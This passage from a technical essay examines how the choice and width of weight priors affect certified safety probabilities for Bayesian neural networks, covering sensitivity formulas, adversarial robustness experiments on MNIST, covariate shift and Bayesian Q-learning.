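With three hidden layers of 256 neurons, however, the gap on the robot-arm data grew to 69, which is too wide to be useful in practice. Subdividing the activations more finely would tighten the bounds, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Two regions per hidden layer were still enough in almost all the experiments. The method also bounds only the averaged prediction, not $P_{\text{safe}}$, so an operator who plans to install a single network drawn from the posterior still has to rely on weight boxes, a finite set of samples or a statistical estimate.

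## How the width of the prior moves the certified probability

The prior's effect on a certificate is easiest to isolate in a model with a single weight, where the posterior and $P_{\text{safe}}$ both have exact formulas. Any change in the certified probability then comes from the prior, not from a crude approximation or a loose bound.

### One weight and four priors

Suppose that $y=wx$ plus noise with variance 1, and that the prior on $w$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $v$. The data matter only through two sums, here $\sum x^2=4$ and $\sum xy=8$. The posterior is again Gaussian, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$:

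$$m=\frac{8}{4+1/v},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{4+1/v}.$$

The safety requirement is that the output $wx$ stay at or below 2.5 for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The output is largest at $x=1$ if $w$ is positive and never exceeds zero otherwise, so the safe set is $H=\{w\le2.5\}$. Its probability is $P_{\text{safe}}=\Phi\big((2.5-m)/s\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The last column of the table is for a requirement that sets a lower bound instead, with the output at $x=1$ being at least 1.5.

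| Prior variance $v$ | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | $P_{\text{safe}}$, output at most 2.5 | $P_{\text{safe}}$, output at least 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.571 | 0.267 | nearly 1 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 1.600 | 0.447 | 0.978 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 1.951 | 0.494 | 0.867 | 0.820 |
| 100 | 1.995 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.839 |

The data alone give an estimate of $8/4=2$ with a standard error of 0.5. A true weight of 2.6 would be unsafe, and it is compatible with the data. It is only 1.2 standard errors from the estimate, and an estimate misses the truth by at least that much in about 23% of datasets. But with $v=0.1$, the unsafe weights hold only about $3\times10^{-13}$ of the posterior mass. The calculation is correct, but under this prior 2.6 lies more than eight standard deviations from zero, so the modeller had practically ruled it out before seeing the data.

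More data weakens the prior's influence, though perhaps more slowly than hoped. With ten times as much data, pointing exactly to a true weight of 2.6 (so that $\sum x^2=40$ and $\sum xy=104$), the prior with variance 0.1 still gives $P_{\text{safe}}=0.9985$, compared with 0.41 for variance 1 and 0.26 for variance 100. With a hundred times the original data, $P_{\text{safe}}$ under the narrowest prior falls to 0.23. Lowering the temperature would change all these figures, even with the prior fixed.

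The last column shows that a narrow prior can make a system look safer or less safe, depending on whether a zero output is safe, because the prior pulls the function towards zero. In a real network, small weights make the output nearly constant. That may be harmless in a controller that must avoid sudden movements, but not in one that must brake hard when something appears in front of it.

### The effect of a small change in width

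Repeating this calculation for a real network would mean running the inference again for every prior variance. The rate of change at the current variance is much cheaper to get. Let $d$ be the number of weights, $p_v(w)$ the Gaussian prior with variance $v$ on each, and $L(w)=p(\mathcal D\mid w)$ the likelihood. The indicator $1_H(w)$ equals 1 if the network with weights $w$ is safe and 0 otherwise. Then

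$$P_{\text{safe}}(v)=\frac{\int 1_H(w)\,L(w)\,p_v(w)\,dw}{\int L(w)\,p_v(w)\,dw}.$$

Only $p_v$ depends on $v$. Differentiating it multiplies it by

$$u(w)=\frac{d}{dv}\log p_v(w)=-\frac{d}{2v}+\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2v^2},$$

where the $d$ on the right is the number of weights. The quotient rule turns the derivative of $P_{\text{safe}}$ into $\mathbb E[1_H u]-\mathbb E[1_H]\,\mathbb E[u]$, with both averages over the posterior. This is the covariance of $1_H$ and $u$. The constant term in $u$ contributes nothing to a covariance, which leaves

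$$\frac{dP_{\text{safe}}}{dv}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(1_H(w),\,\lVert w\rVert^2\big)}{2v^2}.$$

The formula is a special case of a theorem that Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, state for the posterior average of any function and trace back to work from the 1980s and 1990s. Since $1_H$ takes only the values 0 and 1, the covariance can also be written as

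$$P_{\text{safe}}(1-P_{\text{safe}})\Big(\mathbb E\big[\lVert w\rVert^2\mid\text{safe}\big]-\mathbb E\big[\lVert w\rVert^2\mid\text{unsafe}\big]\Big).$$

If the unsafe networks have larger weights on average, widening the prior lowers $P_{\text{safe}}$. If they have smaller weights, widening raises it.

In the one-weight example, the derivative of $P_{\text{safe}}$ with respect to the variance $v$ is $-0.048$ at $v=1$. A linear estimate from this derivative gives a fall of 0.0048 in $P_{\text{safe}}$ if the variance rises to 1.1, which matches the exact calculation. The linear estimate is far off for large changes, giving 0.54 at $v=10$, where the true value is 0.867.

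Posterior samples are enough to estimate the covariance. The estimate is the sample covariance of $h_n$ and $\lVert w_n\rVert^2$, where $h_n=1$ if the verifier proves the sampled network $w_n$ safe and $h_n=0$ if not. A certificate for a finite set of samples already requires each $h_n$, so the estimate takes little extra computation. The result is the sensitivity of the provably safe share, and that share is also the number used in a safety case.

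In *PosCoSeA*, Ohkubo and Iba (2026) tested the same identity for the removal of one observation from the data. In this case, the covariance is between the quantity of interest and the log-likelihood of that observation. They fitted a regression model with seven coefficients to simulated counts, deliberately omitting a source of variation that was in the simulation. They then compared the predicted effect of removing each observation with the result of refitting the model without it. The two agreed closely for datasets of 50, 100 and 200 observations. Applied to a certificate, this method would show which training examples most affect the certified probability.

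The sensitivity is harder to estimate for a neural network than for a model with seven coefficients. If all 50 sampled networks pass, every $h_n$ equals 1 and the estimated sensitivity is exactly zero, even if the true sensitivity is not. The squared norm also becomes noisier as weights are added. Suppose most weights keep roughly their prior spread, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.9, and we have 1,000 independent samples. For a network with 1,000 weights, the predicted effect of a 10% change in variance then has a standard error of about 0.02. For 100,000 weights it is about 0.2, which is too large for the prediction to be useful.

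The covariance formula does not directly apply to a mean-field posterior, because it assumes that Bayes' rule turns the new prior into the new posterior, whereas variational inference would fit a new $q$. Giordano and colleagues derive the sensitivity of the fitted $q$ by solving a system of linear equations, which in their experiments was more than ten times faster than sampling. Their result approximates the sensitivity of $P_{\text{safe}}$ under the exact posterior only if variational inference estimates $P_{\text{safe}}$ well for all the priors considered.

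### Why low sensitivity can be misleading

At $v=0.1$, the derivative in the one-weight example is about $-8\times10^{-11}$, so a sensitivity check would make the least trustworthy of the four certificates look the most stable. The derivative is this small because of the factor $P_{\text{safe}}(1-P_{\text{safe}})$. When almost no posterior mass is unsafe, a slightly wider Gaussian still puts almost none in the unsafe region.

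Mixing in a different prior is a better test. *Fast Measurements of Robustness to Changing Priors in Variational Bayes* (2016) considers the prior $(1-\epsilon)p_0+\epsilon p_c$, where $p_c$ is an alternative to the original prior $p_0$. Let $p_0$ have variance 0.1 and $p_c$ variance 10, and suppose the modeller gives the alternative a probability of 1%. The data are about 46 times more probable under the wide prior than under the narrow one, so the posterior probability of the alternative rises to

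$$\frac{0.01\times46.1}{0.99+0.01\times46.1}\approx0.32.$$

$P_{\text{safe}}$ becomes $0.68\times1+0.32\times0.867\approx0.958$. A 1% doubt about the prior raises the unsafe mass from three parts in ten trillion to more than 4%. The factor of 46 also shows that the narrow prior fits these data badly, which would not be visible from a certificate.

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding such conflicts between prior and data. The method raises the prior to a power $\alpha$ close to 1, which for a Gaussian changes the variance from $v$ to $v/\alpha$. It does not refit the model but gives each existing sample the weight $p(w_n)^{\alpha-1}$, and the weighted share of safe samples estimates the new $P_{\text{safe}}$. It includes a warning for when a few samples dominate the weighted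 average.

That warning would come up often for neural networks. Going from variance 1.0 to 1.1 corresponds to $\alpha\approx0.91$. If the weights are still spread roughly as in the prior, the effective number of samples is multiplied by $0.99^{d/2}$ for $d$ weights. The reduction is negligible for a single weight, but with 1,000 weights, 1,000 samples are equivalent to about seven. With 100,000 weights the method fails, and one has to sample again under the new prior.

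Kallioinen and colleagues also warn against using their diagnostic to adjust priors repeatedly until the warnings disappear. Someone could likewise be tempted to adjust a prior until a certificate passes. If deployment requires $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98, the one-weight system narrowly fails at 0.978 with a prior variance of 1, but passes at 0.983 with a variance of 0.9. Few people could justify preferring 1 to 0.9, so it would be sensible to fix the prior before computing the certificate.

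### A bound that covers any similar prior

Sensitivity describes small changes of one particular kind. There is also a bound that holds for every prior sufficiently close to the original one. Let $p_1$ be the prior behind the certificate and $p_2$ another, and suppose that

$$a\le\frac{p_2(w)}{p_1(w)}\le b\qquad\text{for all }w.$$

The posterior odds of safety are the safe mass divided by the unsafe mass, and the normalising constant $p(\mathcal D)$ cancels in this ratio. Replacing $p_1$ with $p_2$ multiplies the integral over the safe set by at most $b$ and the integral over the unsafe set by at least $a$. The reverse case is similar, which gives

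$$\frac ab\cdot\text{odds}_1\ \le\ \text{odds}_2\ \le\ \frac ba\cdot\text{odds}_1 .$$

The odds of safety therefore change by a factor of at most $b/a$, whatever the data, the network or the safety requirement. A certified $P_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.98 means odds of at least 49. If $b/a=2$, the odds under the other prior are at least 24.5, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.961. If $b/a=10$, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.831.

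The trouble is that two priors over many weights are almost never close in this sense. Take independent Gaussians with variances 1.0 and 1.1. At the origin, the density of the narrower one is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1.1}\approx1.05$ for each weight. With 1,000 weights the factor is

$$1.1^{500}\approx5\times10^{20}.$$

The wider prior is denser far from the origin, by a factor that grows without limit, so no finite $b/a$ exists even for one weight. Considering only weight vectors typical of the prior would exclude the extremes. With 1,000 weights of variance 1, $\lVert w\rVert^2$ nearly always lies between 866 and 1,134. Even within this range, the ratio of the two densities varies by a factor of about 200,000, which shrinks odds of 49 to about 0.0002.

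A more careful definition of closeness gives a finite value, but still a very large one. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025) uses a density ratio class, which contains every prior whose shape fits between a lower and an upper function. The size of the class is $r$, the area under the upper function divided by the area under the lower one. For Gaussian bounds centred on zero, the paper's condition requires $r$ to be at least the product of the weights' standard deviation ratios. With 1,000 weights, spanning the variances 1.0 and 1.1 again requires $r$ to be at least $5\times10^{20}$.

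For one weight, the class gives a bound close to the exact value. In the earlier example, it guarantees a $P_{\text{safe}}$ of at least 0.970 for every prior between the two bounds, and the exact value for variance 1.1 is 0.973. Wang and colleagues note that combining separate classes for many parameters gives conservative results. With many weights, the bound becomes useless because it allows for a prior that shifts mass from exactly the safe weights to exactly the unsafe ones. Changing the variance from 1.0 to 1.1 might not do this, so a useless bound does not mean that the certificate is fragile. Useful guarantees need a more restricted set of priors.

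### Prior variance and attacks on image classifiers

In *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, Blaas and Roberts (2021) ran the most direct experiment on prior width and robustness, testing whether a narrower prior makes a Bayesian network harder to attack. Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. If the constant is small, a small perturbation cannot move the output far.

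For a network with fixed weights, the product of the norms of its weight matrices is an upper limit on this constant, provided the activation function does not amplify differences, as is the case for ReLU. (The norm of a matrix limits how much it can stretch a vector.) For the averaged prediction $g(x)$ with independent layers, the product of the average norms takes its place:

$$|g(x)-g(x')|\ \le\ \Big(\prod_{l}\mathbb E\lVert W^l\rVert\Big)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

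If the entries of a matrix with $C$ elements have means $M^l$ and variance $v$, the average norm is at most $\sqrt{\lVert M^l\rVert^2+Cv}$, so smaller means and a smaller variance reduce this bound. Blaas and Roberts argue that with mean-field variational inference, a narrower prior reduces the means and variances of the fitted weights. They consider each parameter separately and show that its old optimum is too large under the narrower prior. This shows which way each parameter first moves, but it does not quite settle where the parameters end up once they have all adjusted to one another.

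The Lipschitz constant goes to zero as the prior variance does, but they also recognised that this might happen only because the network then ignores its input, which would make the theory true but uninformative. To check, they trained networks on 5,000 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The networks had hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 neurons, and the prior variance was 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. Each prediction was an average over 100 sampled networks.

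The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blaas and Roberts used three versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that increases the network's error, and reported the strongest. The results are averages over five random seeds, on 1,000 test images:

| Dataset and prior variance | Accuracy without attack | Lipschitz estimate | Loss under attack | Accuracy under attack | Predictions unchanged by attack |
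|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.01 | 10% | 0.0 | 2.3 | 10.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.5% | 3.7 | 3.6 | 23.6% | 28.3% |
| MNIST, 1 | 94.8% | 7.6 | 6.6 | 30.9% | 35.7% |
| MNIST, 10 | 93.3% | 32.6 | 18.5 | 20.5% | 25.4% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.01 | 8.8% | 0.0 | 2.3 | 8.8% | 100.0% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | 83.4% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 6.2% | 16.0% |
| FashionMNIST, 1 | 82.7% | 12.7 | 19.0 | 8.3% | 17.1% |
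| FashionMNIST, 10 | 80.5% | 32.3 | 17.5 | 8.8% | 18.2% |

Blaas and Roberts computed Lipschitz estimates from pairs of test images. The estimates rise with the prior variance, as predicted, but the data limit the effect. On MNIST, raising the variance from 0.1 to 10 increases the estimate by a factor of about 15,000 for networks drawn from the prior and by a factor of nine for the posterior.

The networks with variance 0.01 look perfectly robust because their output is the same for every input, so no attack can change it. The prior is so narrow that training cannot move the weights far enough from zero to fit the data, and accuracy is only about 11% even on the training images. The loss of 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, the loss of a classifier that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. These networks would get a perfect certificate for every image if the safe set required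 only an unchanged prediction, but they would fail on about nine images in ten if it required the correct class.

Among the networks that learned something, accuracy under attack shows no clear trend. On MNIST it peaks at variance 1. On FashionMNIST it rises slightly with the variance, contrary to the argument, but every figure is below the 10% expected from random guessing.

One explanation Blaas and Roberts consider is that a narrow prior shrinks the margin (the gap between the highest and second-highest outputs) as well as the slope, so a smaller change in the outputs is enough to change the decision. They doubt this because the loss under attack mostly falls as the prior narrows, but the loss seems to be weak evidence here. Halving all the raw outputs of a single network halves its slope and margin and leaves every decision the same, yet it lowers the loss when an attack succeeds because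 wrong answers become less confident.

Attacks give only an upper bound on robustness. On MNIST with variance 1, the attacks found an error for 69.1% of the images, so true robust accuracy at this perturbation size is at most 30.9%. It could be much lower, because a better attack might succeed on the rest. With variance 0.1, the upper bound is 23.6%, but two upper bounds cannot show which network is more robust.

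Prior width may also affect how well an attack works. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined earlier reports of Bayesian networks that kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under attack. They found that very large raw outputs had caused numerical overflow, which made many gradients zero and left the attack with no direction to follow. After they corrected this and other errors in the attack code, accuracy fell to 2.2%. A wide prior allows larger weights and hence larger outputs, so a researcher comparing prior variances could mistake a failing attack for robustness.

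In appendix B.2, Feng and colleagues summarise the results of Blaas and Roberts as a trade-off in which small prior variances improve robustness but prevent the network from fitting the data, and large variances do the opposite. This summary fits the argument about very small and very large variances better than it fits the measurements. Accuracy without attack hardly changes between variances 0.1 and 10, and accuracy under attack does not fall steadily as the variance grows.

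Feng and colleagues varied the prior variance in their own experiments, but they varied the learning rate, weight decay and number of training passes along with it. Robust accuracy differed substantially between settings for small perturbations and hardly at all for the largest ones. Their plots show the range over all settings, so readers cannot isolate the effect of the prior.

### The missing experiment

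None of these experiments computed a certificate. No published study appears to compare certified bounds across priors with the inference method held fixed. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues used a single prior variance for each combination of task and training method, such as 0.5 for concrete, 0.25 for the power plant and 2.0 for MNIST. Adams and colleagues varied the sizes of the network and the input set. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) gives every weight and bias a prior variance of 1.

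*Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) scores a network by the highest probability for a wrong class minus the probability for the correct one, so a positive score means a mistake. It averages this score over different fractions of the output distribution. For a FashionMNIST network under pixel noise, the average was $-0.19$ over all outcomes but $0.89$ over the worst quarter, each with a statistical margin of 0.1. Prior width could well affect the worst quarter more than the overall average, because it changes how widely the sampled networks disagree, but the study does not compare priors.

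Measuring the effect of prior width directly would not be difficult for a small network. One could fix the architecture, the data and the verifier, run HMC for five or six prior variances, and certify the networks sampled at each. Most of the time would go to sampling, since sampled networks are quick to certify.

The result would need careful interpretation, because the prior also affects how tight the bounds are. A weight that the data barely constrain keeps roughly the prior's standard deviation, $\sqrt v$. If the posterior is Gaussian, the sides of the weight boxes are proportional to the standard deviation, so quadrupling $v$ doubles them. With two layers of such weights, the worst-case output can be up to four times as large, while the safe set stays the same. Sampled networks have no weight boxes, but larger weights still widen the range that interval propagation computes from the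 input set. The certified probability could therefore fall as the prior widens, even if the true $P_{\text{safe}}$ stayed the same.

Upper bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$ would help separate the two effects. If the upper bound for one prior lies below the lower bound for another, the true values must differ. The experiment would also have to report ordinary accuracy for each variance, because otherwise the constant network would appear best.

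## When a standard prior over weights is a poor belief about functions

However wide or narrow it is, the standard prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Safety requirements are about outputs, and so is most of what a modeller knows in advance, for example that a slight change in an aircraft's position should rarely change the right advisory. Whether the prior is reasonable therefore depends on the functions it makes probable, although it looks neutral because it treats all weights alike.

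### From weights to functions

Drawing weights from the prior and computing the network's output gives a random function, so a prior over weights always induces a prior over functions. If $\mathbf f$ stands for the outputs at some chosen inputs, then

$$p(\mathbf f)=\int p(\mathbf f\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

The architecture determines $p(\mathbf f\mid w)$, since each $w$ produces exactly one $\mathbf f$. For a deep network the integral has no simple form, but samples are easy to draw.

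Giving each weight a standard Gaussian prior can imply a belief about functions that the modeller probably did not intend. For example, a chain of $L$ single neurons without activation functions has output $f^w(x)=w_L\cdots w_2w_1x$. Under this prior, the variance of the slope is 1 at any depth, but the median size of the slope is 0.67 with one weight, 0.37 with two and 0.008 with eight. The variance stays at 1 because a few draws have extremely steep slopes. If safety means that the output changes by at most 0.1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the probability of safety before any data is 8% with one weight and about 81% with eight.

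Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, drew functions from networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers and a standard Gaussian prior over weights. The deeper the network, the more the functions looked like horizontal lines. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) describes how the distribution of outputs also gets heavier tails as depth increases, so extreme values become more common than under a Gaussian.

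Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional image classifier, from a standard Gaussian prior and computed its class probabilities on the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes for every image. But averaged over 100 draws, the probabilities were close to uniform, so the prior would have seemed neutral to someone who checked only the average. Scaling the variance to the size of each layer gave similar results. Like the constant networks of Blaas and Roberts, such functions look safe only if the safe set accepts any unchanged prediction.

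It would therefore be useful to run the verifier on networks drawn from the prior as well. Suppose the certified $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.98 under the posterior, or odds of 49 to 1. If $P_{\text{safe}}$ was 0.81 under the prior, the data raised the odds by a factor of about 12. If it was 0.08, the data raised the odds by a factor of more than 500. The certificate is the same in both cases, but much more of it comes from the prior in the first.

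Not everyone agrees that the standard prior is a problem. In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues found "no strong evidence that standard Gaussian priors are particularly bad", and concluded that the details of a weight prior can have a relatively minor effect on performance. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin reached a similar conclusion in 2026 for simple families of priors under approximate inference. But a prior can give good average performance on familiar inputs and still be a poor belief about unfamiliar ones, and a certificate may well cover inputs unlike the training data.

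### What trained weights look like

One way to look for a better prior is to examine the weights that ordinary training produces. For *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained networks without weight decay, so that no assumed prior would affect the result. In a dense network, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian. A Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as $e^{-|w|/b}$, fitted them better. With equal variances, a weight more than four standard deviations from zero is about 55 times as probable under a Laplace distribution as under a Gaussian.

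A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. The main finding for these layers was spatial correlation, meaning that neighbouring weights in a filter tended to have similar values. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, later layers had stronger correlations, and their weight distributions had more Gaussian tails. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that early filters respond to small areas, so they have a few large weights and many close to zero.

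They then used these observations to choose priors, and sampled from the resulting posteriors. For dense networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, heavy-tailed priors gave lower test error than the Gaussian in almost all cases. For convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors mostly did worse, even though the weights of the convolutional network trained on MNIST also had heavy tails. These networks did better with a Gaussian prior in which the correlation between weights in a filter decays with distance and is 0.37 for adjacent weights. The gain was small on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and for ResNet-20 it was considerable only at low temperatures.

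The convolutional result suggests that a prior must match more than the histogram of individual weights, because the function depends on how the weights combine. Trained weights also reflect the optimiser and the starting point as well as the task. Fortuin and colleagues acknowledge some risk of overfitting when the data influence the choice of prior, although they took only the general shape of the distribution from the trained networks.

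Better accuracy did not always come with better uncertainty estimates. In dense networks, heavy-tailed priors made the stated probabilities less reliable on rotated MNIST digits but more reliable on FashionMNIST. On small regression datasets from the UCI repository, they brought little or no benefit. The concrete and power-plant tasks that Wicker and colleagues certified use such datasets, so there is no particular reason to expect that a Laplace prior would have made those certificates more trustworthy.

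A verifier for sampled networks would work with any of these priors, since it needs only the list of networks. But the experiments measured errors and uncertainty, not certified bounds, so they do not show whether $P_{\text{safe}}$ would rise or fall.

### Inputs that never vary in training

The clearest case of harm from a standard prior involves covariate shift, where the inputs a system receives after training differ in kind from those it was trained on. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared Bayesian networks sampled with HMC to networks trained in the ordinary way with weight decay. On standard CIFAR-10 test images, a Bayesian ResNet-20 beat the ordinary network's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of them, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

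Their explanation starts from the corner pixels of MNIST images:

1. These pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image.
2. The network always multiplies the first-layer weights attached to them by zero, so the likelihood is the same whatever those weights are.
3. If the prior makes these weights independent of all others, Bayes' rule returns the prior unchanged: $p(w_{ij}\mid\mathcal D)=p(w_{ij})$.
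4. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, because nothing in the data pulls them away from it.
5. In deployment, noise makes the corner pixels brighter. Each sampled network multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result on, while the ordinary network ignores it.

Suppose there are 100 such pixels, the prior variance is 1, and noise raises each pixel to 0.1. The input to each first-layer neuron then changes by a random amount with standard deviation $\sqrt{100\times0.1^2}=1$. An attacker who brightens only the pixels with positive weights can raise the input to a given neuron by about 4.

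Black pixels are easy to spot and remove, but the same argument applies to any linear relation that holds throughout the training inputs. If the prior on the first-layer weights and bias is independent Gaussians with the same variance, and $\sum_j c_jx_j=c_0$ for every training example, then the matching combination $\sum_j c_jw_j-c_0b$ keeps its prior distribution. For example, a controller might have two altitude sensors that agree in all the training data. The data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. If one sensor fails in flight, the readings disagree for the first time, and the network's response to the disagreement comes purely from the prior. Such relations are unavoidable in small datasets. With 100 training images of 784 pixels each, at least 685 independent linear relations hold by accident.

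To test this explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most, and separately along the 50 in which they vary least. The ordinary and Bayesian networks were about equally robust to the first kind of noise. The ordinary network was very robust to the second kind, but the Bayesian one was not. A heavy-tailed prior did not help. With a Laplace prior, a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST images with added fog or brightness fell to the level of random guessing, while an average of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90%.

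Cruder approximations often avoid the problem. Izmailov and colleagues note that Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference do well under covariate shift. The two-sensor example suggests one reason for the mean-field case. Mean-field inference treats the two weights as independent, which gives their sum and difference the same variance. An approximation that fits the tightly constrained sum therefore makes the distribution of the difference too narrow, which is less faithful to the posterior but safer in this example. In theory, this doesn't help with a black pixel, because the best mean-field fit also leaves that pixel's weight at its prior.

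### The consequence for certificates on shifted inputs

Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy and did not compute certificates, but the mechanism affects certificates directly. If the input set $T$ includes only sensor readings that agree, a certificate can be valid and high and still guarantee nothing once a sensor fails. If $T$ includes readings that disagree, the verifier accounts for the random weights, but the certified probability then depends heavily on the prior.

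Suppose the output responds to sensor disagreement through a single weight that the data do not constrain, and that safety means a disagreement of 1 changes the output by at most 1. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is then 0.998 with a prior variance of 0.1, 0.68 with a variance of 1, and 0.25 with a variance of 10. More data eventually corrected a poor prior in the one-weight model of the previous section, but here it would not change these probabilities as long as the sensors agree in every training example.

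Robust training may remove part of the problem. The robust likelihood of Wicker and colleagues includes the network's worst output near each training image, where the corner pixels are no longer all black. The likelihood therefore depends on the weights attached to those pixels, so step 2 of the argument fails. The standard likelihood lacks this dependence, which could be one reason it gave zero certified accuracy, although loose bounds are another. Robust training would not help with shifts larger than the perturbations used in training.

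Izmailov and colleagues propose changing the prior instead. Their EmpCov prior gives the first-layer weights the distribution $\mathcal N(0,\,a\Sigma+\epsilon I)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $a$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the network nearly ignores that direction. The prior needs no labels and little extra computation. With it, a dense network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 became competitive with averages of ordinary networks under distribution shift. However, on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network still did worse than a single ordinary one.

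EmpCov would raise $P_{\text{safe}}$ whenever ignoring the unfamiliar direction is safe. Ignoring it is sensible for faint noise in the corner of an image. When two altitude sensors suddenly disagree, ignoring the direction means acting on a combination of a correct reading and a false one, yet a requirement that the output stay stable would still pass with a high certified probability. The training data contain no evidence in either case that the direction can be ignored, so an engineer has to justify that assumption on other grounds.

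### Redundant weights in large networks

The weights attached to unvarying inputs are a special case of a pattern found throughout large networks. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) studied networks with more neurons than the task requires. They found that many weights have nearly the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior, which they call prior conformity.

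Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights. Near a well-fitting solution, the inverse covariance of the posterior is approximately

$$J^\top\Upsilon J+\frac1v I,$$

where $v$ is the prior variance and $\Upsilon$ depends on the noise in the labels. In a direction $z$ with $Jz=0$, a small step leaves the training predictions unchanged to first order. The data term vanishes there, and the posterior variance is simply $v$. With $d$ weights and $n$ training outputs, there are at least $d-n$ independent directions like this. For example, a network with 100,000 weights and 10,000 training outputs has at least 90,000.

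Many of these directions are harmless because they don't change the function at any input. For example, one can split a neuron into two copies and divide its outgoing weights between them, or double the weights into a ReLU neuron and halve those out of it. Other directions preserve only the predictions at the training inputs, and the function may change between those inputs. There, the spread of the posterior predictions comes from the prior, and so does any certified probability that depends on that spread.

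Kobialka and colleagues checked the pattern with unusually long sampling runs. For a network with four hidden layers, trained on an airfoil regression task, they drew 10 million samples from 10,000 independent chains. Weights in the middle layers closely matched their Gaussian prior, while those in the first and last layers often did not. The weights were also correlated in intricate ways, so the data had still influenced them.

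A histogram of posterior weights that matches the Gaussian prior does not confirm that the prior was right, because redundant weights would match almost any prior. Fortuin and colleagues found heavy tails in single solutions from ordinary training without a prior, so their result does not contradict such a match.

Kobialka and colleagues recommend the independent Gaussian prior with equal variances. It treats interchangeable neurons alike, and in large networks it helps connect separate peaks of the posterior, making it smoother and easier to sample. Their measure of predictive quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains. These are good reasons to use the prior for sampling, but they do not show that the functions between the training points are plausible.

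Prior conformity also makes weight-box certificates harder to compute. A box has to cover the full width of the prior in redundant directions, even if moving along them does not change the function. Interval propagation cannot account for changes in different weights that cancel out, so its output range widens anyway.

### Priors and likelihoods in Q-learning

The evidence so far comes from networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent collects its own data, and its uncertainty affects what it tries next. A Q-network estimates the total future reward of each available action. With a Bayesian Q-network, the agent can draw one network from the posterior, follow it for a while, and then draw another, which leads it to explore actions whose value is still uncertain. A prior that wrongly excludes some values can stop the agent from ever trying a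 good action.

Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, trained ordinary Q-networks on 18 simulated environments and again found weights with heavier tails than a Gaussian. They then replaced the Gaussian prior of a Bayesian agent with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation. The agent earned higher rewards on a set of small video games, although they had tuned its other settings for the Gaussian. A prior fitted to the weights of agents trained on other environments did better still. Those environments did not include the test games, so the improvement cannot come from having seen those games.

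Changing the likelihood was less successful. The usual likelihood assumes that the temporal difference error, the gap between the agent's current estimate and an updated one, follows a Gaussian distribution. Van der Vaart and colleagues tested this assumption in 19 environments and rejected it in every one. They also rejected the logistic distribution, a common alternative. But when they fitted a likelihood to the errors of a well-trained agent, the new agents performed much worse than those with only an improved prior, and in one game they learned nothing. Van der Vaart and colleagues had predicted difficulties because the fitted likelihood has a sharp peak, which makes gradient-based training unstable, and because errors are much more widely distributed early in training.

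A wrong likelihood is in one respect worse than a wrong prior, because a prior's influence usually fades as data accumulate, at least in directions the data constrain, whereas a wrong likelihood can make the posterior settle in the wrong place with the wrong width. A certificate for such an agent would need to justify both the prior and the likelihood. The rewards in these experiments also measure game performance, and an agent can earn more while taking more dangerous actions.

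### Choosing a prior by its functions

Instead of adjusting weights and hoping for reasonable functions, one can begin with the functions. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions for which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. Tran and colleagues use, among others,

$$\kappa(x,x')=A^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right),$$

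where the amplitude $A$ sets the typical size of the outputs and the lengthscale $\ell$ sets how quickly they vary.

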